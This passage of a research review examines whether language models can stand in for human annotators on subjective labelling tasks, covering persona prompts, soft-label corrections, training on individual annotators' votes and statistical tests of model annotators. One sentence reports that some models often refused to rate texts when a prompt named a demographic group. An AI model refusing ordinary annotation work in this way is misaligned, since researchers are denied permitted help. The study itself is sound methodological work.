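Lai and colleagues then looked for the annotators whom each model resembled. For every human label, they calculated a mismatch score from the model's probabilities:

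(1/K) × [(1 − p(y))² + Σ p(j)²]

K is the number of possible ratings, p(y) is the model's probability for the rating the person chose, and the sum covers all the other ratings. Suppose a model gives one of five ratings a probability of 80% and another 20%. The score is 0.016 for a person who chose the first and 0.256 for a person who chose the second. The researchers summarised each person's scores by their three quartiles. They did the same for the model, using only its ghost predictions, to get the profile of the "ghost annotator" in the title. They then counted how many members of each demographic group were among the quarter of annotators whose profiles were most similar to the ghost annotator's.

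If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, the figure was lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa (21% to 22%) and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania (28% to 29%) in all four models, whatever their size. Lai and colleagues suggest that the models' pretraining corpora under-represent sub-Saharan African views of what is offensive.

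The evidence for this is weak. There were 169 young men from sub-Saharan Africa, so 21% to 22% is about 36 people, six fewer than the 42 expected by chance. Chance alone would often produce a shortfall that large. Finding the same shortfall with other models and datasets adds little evidence, because the same 169 people appear in every comparison. When the researchers built the profiles from the offensiveness dataset itself, the figure for this group ranged from 13% for one Llama model to 27% for another.

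The profiles also don't record which texts the mismatches occurred on. Two people who disagree with a model equally often can have identical quartiles even if they disagree with it about entirely different comments. The near-identical results for different models may therefore come from how the method ranks these annotators rather than from anything the models learned.

### Annotators far from the majority

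If the majority-label account is right, annotators who resemble the majority should also resemble the model. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, using six models and Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotions or moral themes. As in the emotion experiments described earlier, they estimated each model's prior from its answers when its examples had random labels. They then measured how closely each of 11 annotators matched the majority label and the prior.

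The two measures tended to be negatively related. Of the 12 correlations (six models on two datasets), seven were negative and four positive. So annotators closer to the majority were often further from the model's prior. When the researchers ranked the majority label alongside the individual annotators by similarity to the prior, it came in at only the 33rd percentile on average.

This would count against the majority-label account and fit the convergence claim, because a judgement can be typical of a corpus written by millions of people without being typical of the few annotators who labelled a dataset. But if each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least seven of eleven would be negative about 27% of the time. Only two of the negative correlations and one of the positive ones were statistically significant, and the significance tests counted three runs with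 the same annotators as separate observations. Each correlation is based on five or six annotators and at most 100 texts per group of annotators.

The same study suggests why models may follow an individual annotator more easily than a majority. Suppose half of a dataset's annotators call any swearing offensive, the other half count only insults, and three random annotators label each tweet. Two nearly identical tweets could get opposite majority labels because different people labelled them. A model given both as examples would have no consistent rule to learn, whereas labels from either kind of annotator alone would follow one.

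One annotator in the moral dataset applied the label "authority" more readily than the others, sometimes at the mere mention of an authority figure. When the prompt included that person's labels, the models' F1 scores for predicting their use of "authority" rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o mini's score without written reasoning rose from 0.23 to 0.40. In the main experiments without written reasoning, including an annotator's own labels also tended to improve predictions more for annotators further from the majority (17 of 24 trends fit this pattern, counting both final scores and improvement). With written reasoning, the trends were mixed.

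Alipour and colleagues used a much larger sample and found evidence of the opposite pattern for offensiveness. The models they tested agreed more often with annotators who were close to the average of their own demographic group. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that models agreed more with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders.

The difference may come from how much the annotators' rules varied. Nakamura and colleagues' coders all applied the same codebook, so voting mostly removed individual mistakes and left labels that followed it. The annotators of emotions and moral themes had more freedom to apply their own rules, and their majority vote may not follow any one of them. In that case, a poor match with the majority label would be weak evidence about whether the model had learned a judgement that some of the annotators shared.

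## Attempts to make models reproduce the spread of human labels

If prompting or further training can make a model's labels follow the spread of human views, convergence is a default that researchers can change. But a useful method has to make labels vary only where people disagree. Like raising the temperature, these methods could match the annotators' disagreement about the Covid tweet but also produce disagreement about an insult that everyone finds offensive.

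### Persona prompts

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person with a stated background or character. It is one of the cheapest methods because it needs no human labels. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version with nine models on POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness. They asked, for example, how offensive a White person would find a text, and compared the answer with White annotators' average rating.

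Naming the group in the prompt brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness but made no difference to GPT-4, and it moved both models further from Black annotators' ratings of politeness. Some models, particularly GPT-3.5 and Tulu2, also refused fairly often to rate texts when the prompt named a group. Even a perfect match would have reproduced only part of the spread, because the target was each group's average, which hides disagreement within the group.

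Sarumi and colleagues used personas to stand in for individual annotators. The personas mostly agreed with one another more than people did. Raising the temperature made them disagree more, but much of the extra disagreement seems to have been noise. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each annotator's labels, either from the text alone or from the text plus a code identifying the annotator. The code should improve the predictions if annotators have consistent habits.

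| Labels | Agreement between annotators | F1, text only | F1, text and annotator code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets, people | 0.35 | 0.686 | 0.776 |
| Brexit tweets, personas at temperature 0 | 0.81 | 0.722 | 0.693 |
| Brexit tweets, personas at temperature 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.566 | 0.524 |
| Chatbot conversations, people | 0.65 | 0.859 | 0.885 |
| Chatbot conversations, personas at temperature 0 | 0.91 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
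| Chatbot conversations, personas at temperature 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.635 |

On the Brexit tweets, knowing which person gave a label raised the prediction score by 0.09, so part of the human disagreement came from stable differences between people. Knowing which persona gave a label raised the score by 0.01 at most and usually made predictions slightly worse. At a temperature of 0.8, the personas' labels were much harder to predict from the text.

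The personas' labels didn't match those of the people they described either. "Olivia" was the best match for seven of the eight annotators of the chatbot conversations, while "Emma", whose description was identical apart from the name, was the best match for none. On the Brexit tweets, the persona of a male Muslim migrant best matched two annotators from the group with a Western background.

Richer descriptions produce more stable differences. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025) drew 1,000 personas from Persona Hub, a collection of short descriptions that language models wrote from web text. One describes a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who hosts Sunday barbecues. Two models with 7 billion parameters labelled 571 posts as toxic or not under each persona. The researchers scored each set of labels against the human majority and compared the scores with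 those from 1,000 runs without a persona.

The scores varied far more with personas than without. When the researchers ran 90 of the personas another 30 times each, the personas kept almost the same order, so the differences weren't random. But they may still not resemble the differences between people. With Mistral, personas described as appreciative or interested in things tended to match the human majority best, while with Qwen, critical or sceptical personas did. If the personas had captured how such people judge toxicity, the same kinds of persona should have matched best with both models.

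Fröhling and colleagues also checked the personas against known differences between human annotators. They added the word "black" or "conservative" to neutral persona descriptions and collected ratings from 1 to 5. In earlier research, conservative annotators had rated posts in African-American English as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. Qwen's average ratings differed in the expected directions, but only by 0.04 points on posts in African-American English and 0.08 on anti-Black posts. Mistral's ratings of anti-Black posts differed in the opposite direction. Only Qwen's shifts on anti-Black posts were statistically significant.

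A few posts showed much larger gaps. Qwen's Black personas rated a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed slur 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did. People from these groups differ on this kind of text, so persona prompts can sometimes add disagreement where people also disagree. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because it never compared the personas' split on each post with the human split.

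### Reworded instructions

Another easy option is to word the instructions in several ways and count the answers across the versions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether rewording affects people and models similarly. People and five models rated offensiveness and labelled emotions using the same ten versions of the instructions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, while each model gave 100 answers.

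The average divergence between a reworded version and the original was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. In the offensiveness task, the human figure was almost the same for a trivial change to a conjunction (0.31) as for adding full definitions (0.33). This suggests that most of the human divergence was sampling noise, since two groups of ten people will differ even under identical instructions. The higher human average therefore doesn't show that people were more sensitive to wording. The models' divergence depended heavily on the change, ranging from 0.03 to 0.10 for the conjunction and from 0.35 to 0.57 for the number of points on the rating scale.

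In a statistical test that pooled all the texts, people's answers changed significantly for five of the nine rewordings in the offensiveness task and three of the nine in the emotion task, so some sensitivity to wording is human-like. But the models' answers also changed in response to things that people largely ignored. Typing errors in the offensiveness labels shifted Falcon3-7B's answers by 0.51 but had no significant effect on people's.

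Rewording also changed the models' answers without bringing them much closer to the human votes. Llama-3.3-70B's divergence from the human votes on offensiveness stayed between 0.56 and 0.64 for every combination of wordings. Asking for an explanation helped somewhat with emotions, where Mistral-7B's divergence fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

The researchers compared the versions separately, without pooling them. Pooling should help a little, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a mixture can't exceed the average divergence of its parts. But it would reproduce human disagreement only if the versions disagreed mainly on texts that people also disagree about. That is plausible for borderline texts, where a small change could alter the label, but less plausible when a model tends to choose whichever option comes first.

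### Labelled examples

A more demanding method is to put human-labelled examples in the prompt, which requires a small set of texts with every annotator's vote. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried this with four open-weight models on three datasets of hateful, offensive or abusive language, using one example per label. They also tried giving no examples and instead telling the models to consider the perspectives of people from different backgrounds.

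Asking the models directly for the split in human labels worked badly. When asked for vote shares, they kept returning a few patterns such as 90–10 and 80–20, much as GPT-3.5 had done in Pavlovic and Poesio's study. When asked for a list of individual votes, they tended to return unanimous or nearly unanimous ones. Choosing examples on which annotators had strongly disagreed gave inconsistent results.

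The soft labels came closer to human votes when the models gave a single label and the researchers read its probability. The table shows the divergence for DeepSeek-7B, the best model on these two datasets.

| Prompt | Brexit tweets (hate speech) | Tweets on three topics (offensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Plain instructions with examples | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Several perspectives | 0.19 | 0.26 |
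| Several perspectives with examples | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Several perspectives and an expert role | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Several perspectives and an expert role, with examples | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Adding examples to the plain prompt improved its results on both datasets, but the best results without examples were at least as good as the best with examples. The best prompt differed between the two datasets, so a researcher would need human votes to choose one.

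A model could get a low divergence here without identifying which tweets divide people. The lowest divergence on the Brexit tweets was 0.18, when the researchers put the least contested examples first. In that test, the model had an accuracy of 88.7% and an average F1 of 0.47 over the two labels. With 168 test tweets, those scores are possible only if the model identified none of the tweets that most annotators had called hateful. Its divergence could still be low because annotators were unanimous on 69% of the tweets in the dataset, and most tweets were not hateful.

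The experiments with relabelled codebooks showed that examples can strongly change a model's labels. But one example per label may be too few to show how a group of people disagrees.

### Correcting the labels afterwards

Researchers can also leave the model's answers alone and adjust the resulting soft labels. This requires a sample of texts with human votes, from which to learn the adjustment. Inoshita and colleagues tested three corrections on their emotion labels, repeatedly fitting them to 1,600 Reddit comments and checking them on another 400:

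- **Temperature scaling** makes all the soft labels sharper or flatter by the same setting.
- **Bias correction** subtracts the model's average excess for each emotion. GPT-5.4-mini chose "disapproval" 18 percentage points too often, so the method takes 18 points off its share for every comment and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.
- **Isotonic regression** learns a separate conversion for each emotion. If people's average share for "disapproval" is 45% on comments where the model's share is 100%, the method replaces 100% with 45%. The one restriction is that a higher model share can never convert to a lower corrected share.

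| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B. For those three, it improved the match on only 62% to 64% of comments. All the corrected labels remained much further from the human votes than those of the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier (0.299).

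Bias correction alone produced most of the improvement for GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, which suggests that much of the gain came from correcting the models' general overuse of certain emotion labels. The instruction to select every emotion that applied may have encouraged this overuse. Temperature scaling did little because overly sharp labels were not the models' main problem on this task.

None of the three methods can add information about a text that is missing from the model's answers. Suppose a model chooses only "disapproval" for two comments on every run, but people agree about the first and split evenly on the second. The comments then have identical soft labels, so each method will give them the same corrected label, which may match human labels on average but be wrong for both comments. Inoshita and colleagues state that isotonic regression also improved the correlation between the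 models' uncertainty and human disagreement, but they give no figures.

### Training on vote shares

Training can teach a model which features of a text divide people, but this requires more human votes. Training on the majority label pushes a classifier towards 100% "offensive" on the Covid tweet, while training on vote shares pushes it towards 60%, where the loss is lowest.

Singh and colleagues trained the same small network on each of the two kinds of target, using numerical representations of the texts from a separate OpenAI model as input. They measured how far the network's predictions were from the human vote shares with KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting the wrong shares, where 0 is a perfect match. Training on vote shares reduced the divergence by 13% on natural language inference (from 0.367 to 0.319, with 100 votes per item) and by 16% on politeness (from 0.430 to 0.361,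 with about seven votes per text). The paper's headline figure of 32% applies only to its image data.

The classifiers also became better at identifying texts that divide people. On the inference data, the correlation between their uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. This is still low, and Kohli's classifiers reached 0.64 with real votes, so the network or its training probably limited the result more than the votes did.

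In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), small classifiers trained on human vote shares matched people significantly better on items that divided annotators than did classifiers trained on the original single labels or on artificial soft labels. On items without such disagreement, they did about as well as classifiers trained on the majority of the new votes. Making every prediction less certain would have worsened the match on those items, so training on human votes seems to have added uncertainty where people disagreed.

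These results come from small classifiers, but similar training can work for language models. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching annotators' vote shares, with extra weight on highly ambiguous texts. It reports that the model matched human votes more closely and improved in ordinary accuracy on both emotion and inference tasks. Ni and colleagues had attributed reasoning models' poor predictions on contested texts to training on checkable answers. If they are right, the problem may be rewarding a single correct answer rather than reinforcement learning itself.

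### Training on individual annotators

A model can also learn how each annotator labels and then add up the labels it predicts for them. Suppose six of ten annotators object to any swearing, and all ten object to insults. A model that has learned these habits will predict a 6–4 split on the Covid tweet and a unanimous vote on the insult, even if its training data contained no similar tweet.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators, an average of 56 each. The labels covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identifying number, or both.

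On new texts, demographic details improved predictions of each person's label, but the person's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. The number also brought the predicted label shares closer to the real ones, mainly on texts that divided people. On every task except offensiveness, the model then predicted the shares almost as well for divisive texts as for those on which people mostly agreed. Among these methods, this is the clearest case of a model reproducing disagreement on the texts where people disagreed.

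The improvement didn't carry over to new people. When the test included only annotators absent from the training data, demographics and identifying numbers helped negligibly at most. A new person's number contains no information, but demographics would have helped if the model had learned how groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so that these details identified them individually.

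The weak effect of demographics may be due more to the annotators than to the model. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in labels on several datasets, including three of theirs. If background matters that little, no method can recover much of the spread from it, which also helps explain why demographic prompts work poorly.

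*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, which had separate tasks for predicting vote shares and predicting individual votes. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. A system can predict the shares correctly but assign the votes to the wrong people. If six of ten annotators chose "offensive", a system that predicts "offensive" for the four who disagreed and for only two of the six has no error on the shares, but it is wrong about eight of the ten people.

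Two teams used language models to predict each annotator's labels, then calculated the vote shares from those predictions. One trained its model on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement, fine-tuned it on each competition dataset, and put as many of the annotator's past labels in the prompt as would fit. The other did no such training and put ten examples per annotator in the prompt. A system built on XLM-R, a smaller multilingual classifier, ranked first at predicting vote shares for irony, so language models weren't always necessary.

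Another team found that demographic details helped, especially nationality and ethnicity. This seems to conflict with the results of Orlikowski and colleagues, but two of the team's four datasets had only four annotators each, so a few personal details could nearly identify someone. Success on those two datasets is also weak evidence about a wider population, because the spread of labels in each reflects only four people's habits.

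### Training for varied answers in general

All of this training requires votes on the specific task, and often votes from the particular annotators. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tests a more general form of post-training, meant to make a model cover the range of possible answers and adapt to examples in its prompt. The researchers tested it on data from sources they had not used in training, and compared each tuned model with its base version and its usual instruction-tuned version.

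The tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other, so they generally gave more probability to the recorded answers. Their accuracy was about the same in ten comparisons, better in three and worse in two. On tasks with free-text answers, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons. The method therefore mostly preserved the base models' ability, with some improvement.

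The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons, while the new method gave the best calibration of the three versions in 9 of 15 cases. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a split among human labellers, but the contrast suggests that the usual post-training causes some of the damage and that developers could avoid it. A researcher with a new labelling task would still need to include some human-labelled examples in the prompt for the model to adapt to.

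## What follows for replacing human annotators

Whether a model can replace human annotators depends on what its labels are for, since the same model can work well for one purpose and give misleading results for another. A platform may want to know what share of women would find a comment toxic. A linguist may want to know which comments divide people, and a political scientist may need one label per comment for a regression.

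### Estimating a group's average view

Models are most likely to beat human annotators when the aim is to estimate a group's average answer. Suppose 30% of women would call a comment toxic. A researcher who asks one randomly chosen woman gets a yes or a no, which amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0% and is off by 70 or 30 percentage points. A model that estimates 45% is off by 15.

If a share p of the group would say yes, the average answer of k randomly chosen members has an expected squared error of:

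p(1 − p)/k

A model's estimate has an expected squared error of:

b² + v

The model's bias, b, is how far its estimates are off on average, and v is how much they vary between runs. If 30% of women would say yes to this comment (p = 0.3), a model with a bias of 0.15 and no variation has an error of 0.0225. Averaging nine women's answers gives an error of 0.0233, and averaging ten gives 0.021, so the model is more accurate than a panel of up to nine annotators. The model does less well where people mostly agree. If only 5% of women would say yes, a model with the same bias is more accurate than a panel of at most two.

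*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. At least 50 people from the target group had said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and the average of their answers was treated as the correct answer. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of the group would call the comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, whether the target group was men, women or non-binary people. People tended to guess too low, while some models guessed too high. For women's views, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

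The average of three to five human answers is a modest standard, since it typically misses the true share by 20 to 26 points when 30% of a group would say yes. Amin and colleagues' result is still better than that of Li and colleagues, who found that 32 pooled models were worth only about 1.5 human votes on toxicity. The two studies used different comments, and Amin and colleagues asked directly for a percentage, which Ni and colleagues had found more accurate than counting a model's labels.

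Members of a group can do worse than a model at this task because they too are guessing what others think, and their guesses share errors. If each guess has a bias b and a variance V, and the errors of any two guesses correlate at c, the average of k guesses has an expected squared error of:

b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as more people guess. If people guess 10 points too low on average, with V at 0.04 and c at 0.25, one guess has an error of 0.05, and an unlimited number of guesses would still leave 0.02. In the experiment, human estimates improved quickly over the first few guesses and then levelled off. Repeated estimates from one model improved little because they hardly varied, and mixing models from different developers helped only modestly.

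Asking people for their own opinions avoids this error floor. A random sample of women gives an unbiased estimate of women's views, so its error keeps shrinking as the sample grows.

### From one text to many

A model can be more accurate than nine annotators on one comment but much less accurate than human annotators on the average across a whole collection. Suppose 30% of women would call each of 1,000 comments toxic, and a researcher wants to estimate the average share. With one woman's answer per comment, the estimate is typically off by about 1.4 points, because individual differences mostly cancel out. If a model overestimates every comment by 15 points, its average is also off by 15 points. One woman's answer on each of just ten comments would be enough to give a more accurate estimate.

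The model's errors often lean one way, so they don't cancel out as errors in both directions would. GPT-5.4-mini's errors leaned towards "disapproval", and GPT-3.5's towards false alarms on offensive language. Convergence would produce such a lean, but other causes could too. Amin and colleagues compared several models before and after post-training and found that it cut the variation between estimates to about a tenth but generally increased the bias. Estimates that hardly vary can therefore look more trustworthy than they are.

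Models also seem to do worse for small groups. On conversations that people had rated for safety, GPT-OSS-120B's error rose as the target group became more specific, for instance from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The error was also generally higher for less common racial groups. Some of this rise could be noise, since narrower groups have fewer annotators, which makes their measured averages less precise.

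In a separate test on the toxicity data, people did better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would disagree. A model can be roughly right about both groups and still miss the difference between them. If 20% of men and 50% of non-binary people would call a comment toxic, an estimate of 35% for each is only 15 points off, but it shows no difference.

The choice of model and prompt mattered a great deal, and more elaborate instructions did not always help. Turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. The reasoning shifted from estimating how many people in the group would call the comment toxic to judging whether it met a definition of toxicity. Ni and colleagues saw something similar when a reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines instead of the annotators.

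### Why an accurate average may not give the spread

For a yes-or-no question, a group's average also gives its split. If 30% of women would say yes, 70% would say no, so a perfect estimate of the average would recover the spread of women's answers. But estimates can be close on average and still misrepresent which texts are contested. If a model puts the share at 20% when it is really 5%, the estimated variance is 0.16 instead of 0.05, and a comment on which nearly everyone agrees looks fairly divisive.

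On a rating scale, the average gives even less information about the spread of views, since people can have the same average rating whether they agree or are divided. A researcher who wants a model's labels to reflect that spread has to test for it directly, even after using a method meant to widen it. The best-known tests of whether a model can replace an annotator do not test for spread.

### The alternative annotator test

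Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 labelled texts are usually enough. For categories, it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each text, calculate what share of the other annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
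2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the lower cost of model labels. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

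The Covid tweet, with its 6–4 vote for "offensive", shows that the test rewards choosing the majority label. A model that answers "offensive" never loses to an annotator on this tweet. It ties with anyone who chose the same label and beats anyone who chose "not offensive", because six of the remaining nine annotators agree with the model and only three agree with that person.

A model that reproduced the split, answering "offensive" on a random 60% of runs, would do worse than one that always gave the majority label. Whenever it answered "not offensive", it would score below the six annotators who had chosen "offensive". Its chance of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator would be 76%, compared with 100% for the majority-label model.

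Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test always predicts the majority label for categories and the mean for numerical ratings. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a model can supply majority labels, but no evidence that it preserves the spread of human views.

A model can even pass by giving nearly the same answer every time. In one dataset, experts rated how consistent summaries were with the original article, and 89% of their scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on consistency, although the correlation between its scores and the experts' across all four aspects of summary quality was only 0.12. The paper proposes giving more weight to rare labels to prevent this.

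For subjective tasks, it suggests giving more weight to texts that only one annotator flagged, or to annotators from minority groups. This changes whose answers count most, but the comparison is still between one model label and individual human labels.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt. Newer models have long since surpassed those six, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

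### Newer tests and the agreement they reward

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for datasets in which different people labelled different texts. The test draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much chance-adjusted agreement falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. By default, the model passes if the loss of agreement is reliably smaller than 10% of the human disagreement. A passing model can therefore lower agreement from 0.20 to about 0.12, but from 0.72 only to about 0.69.

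Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the default prompt and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. The task mattered most. All eleven models tested on restaurant review sentiment passed, but none passed with the default prompt on hate speech or persuasiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

Adding the model's label to the two human labels raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues see this as a sign that the model may be better than another annotator from the same pool. That is reasonable if people's disagreements are mostly mistakes, but agreement would also rise if the model converged on the majority's judgement and hid real differences of view.

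The paper therefore offers a stricter version of the test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much. It tried this version only on simulated data, and passing it would not show that a model's labels vary on the texts people disagree about.

Another version runs the test separately within each demographic group. On chatbot conversations that people had judged for safety, four models passed when labels from all annotators were pooled. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. This suggests that a model can pass the pooled test while fitting one group poorly. But a model has more chances to fail in 13 tests than in one, and agreement among the annotators was only 0.20, the lowest level at which the paper recommends using the test.

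Testing whether models agree with people cannot reveal errors they share. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which random errors reduce, from validity, which systematic errors reduce. It argues that matching human labels is weak evidence of validity because the human labels may not measure the intended quality. It cites three studies that used the same dataset to check how well models judged the fluency of summaries. One gave the model no definition of fluency, one used its own definition, and one added a confused reference to "disfluency", a term for problems with speech. Close agreement with the human scores would therefore not show that a model had judged the quality the annotators were asked about.

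### Labels for later analysis

Researchers often label texts to study something else, such as whether hate speech is more common on one platform than another. A model's mistakes distort such a comparison most when they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 20% of comments on each of two platforms are hate speech, but people swear more on the second and the model mistakes some of the swearing for hate. If it labels 20% of comments as hate speech on the first platform and 30% on the second, the researcher will find a difference of 10 percentage points that doesn't exist.

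A random sample of human labels can correct this, with the same formula that Nakamura and colleagues apply to ambiguous texts. If g is the model's label and Y the human one, the corrected value is:

g + (S/π)(Y − g)

Suppose a model calls 500 of 1,000 comments offensive, and people then label a random 100 of the 1,000. The model called 50 of these 100 offensive, but people disagree on 15 of them. They find no offensive comments that the model missed. Each comment had a one in ten chance of being picked, so each rejected label represents ten in the full collection, and the corrected total is 500 − 150 = 350.

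*Beyond Hard Labels* examines whether g should be a hard label or a probability. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave a probability for each category on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. The hard label was the category with the highest probability. The researchers ran the same regressions with the hard labels and with the probabilities, and measured how far each set of results was from those based on human labels for the whole collection.

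Probabilities gave more accurate results than hard labels in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset without correction, and in all nine after correction. A probability doesn't have to be accurate to help once people have corrected it. If a model assigns 80% to texts that 55% of people would put in a category, using its figures directly introduces an error, but those figures may still separate likely members of the category from less likely ones.

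The table shows the typical error in the regression results for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. The "learned" correction first trains a simple model to predict human labels from the language model's output and other facts about the text.

| Method | News sentences | Online comments | Protest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, uncorrected | 16.80 | 3.84 | 4.06 |
| Hard labels, uncorrected | 12.27 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
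| Probabilities, direct correction | 9.82 | 5.62 | 4.53 |
| Hard labels, direct correction | 12.40 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| Probabilities, learned correction | 11.30 | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Hard labels, learned correction | 11.51 | 4.81 | 4.40 |
| Human sample only | 12.35 | 5.23 | 5.19 |

Correction doesn't always reduce the error. On the comments and the protest reports, Qwen's uncorrected labels were more accurate than any corrected version. On the comments, direct correction was also less accurate than ignoring the model. Correction removes the model's bias but adds noise from a few hundred human labels, and when the bias is already small, the noise adds more error than the correction removes.

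A researcher can't know in advance that the bias is small, though, and the uncorrected results for the news sentences gave no sign of the larger error. Learned correction with probabilities is the safest choice on this evidence, because it did better than using the human sample alone in all nine combinations.

The probabilities also contain some information about disagreement. Five people labelled each news sentence. When a model labelled a sentence as factual or as the writer's opinion, a higher probability generally meant that more of the five had chosen the same label. Sentences the model labelled as mixed showed no clear pattern. In all six comparisons with human votes, across the news sentences and the comments, the probabilities were closer to the vote shares than the hard labels were, though simply spreading probability across several labels could account for some of that.

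Each text in these regressions had a single human label, usually the category that most annotators chose. Correction therefore recovers the result those labels would have given, which also leaves out the minority view. To include that view, a researcher has to use individual votes or group averages in the correction formula.

### Separate estimates for each group

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimated each age group's average rating from model ratings, then corrected the estimate with a small number of human ratings. They used 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. They repeated the procedure 20 times and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the group's actual average.

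Confidence intervals based on GPT-5.2's ratings alone contained the true average offensiveness rating only 12% of the time with plain instructions, 13% when the prompt described the annotator's background and 53% when it included a few labelled examples. Correcting the estimates raised this to 95%. A model can therefore give a precise but wrong average over many comments, even if it might rival several annotators on one.

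The researchers also tried spending more of the human annotation budget where the model was likely to be wrong. They began with a random sample, trained a small program to predict the model's error from annotators' backgrounds, and collected more ratings from the groups with the largest predicted errors. People aged 50 and over were the hardest group to model. On politeness, this method raised the average number of ratings from them from 9.2 to 12.2 and reduced the average error for this group from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

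This improvement came with larger errors for the other groups. Averaged over the three age groups, the error rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points on politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 on offensiveness. The method makes sense for a researcher who cares most about the group the model represents worst, while simple random sampling is better for overall accuracy. Neither method recovers disagreement within an age group.

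### Human review of model labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether it is cheaper to have people check a model's labels than to have them label texts from scratch. Their experiment had 410 annotators and produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and life during the pandemic, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text suggestions or already highlighted.

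Suggestions did not make the work faster. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those with suggestions took 66 to 91. An extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may explain part of the difference. In the New York task, annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but did no better on a few simple comprehension checks.

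GPT-4's suggestions strongly affected which labels annotators applied. Without help, a majority of the five annotators applied only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87%. The share of these labels that all five applied rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift.

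Showing annotators a model's suggestions can change a study's conclusions. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19, which moved data from the rarest personal motivation to a tie for second most common.

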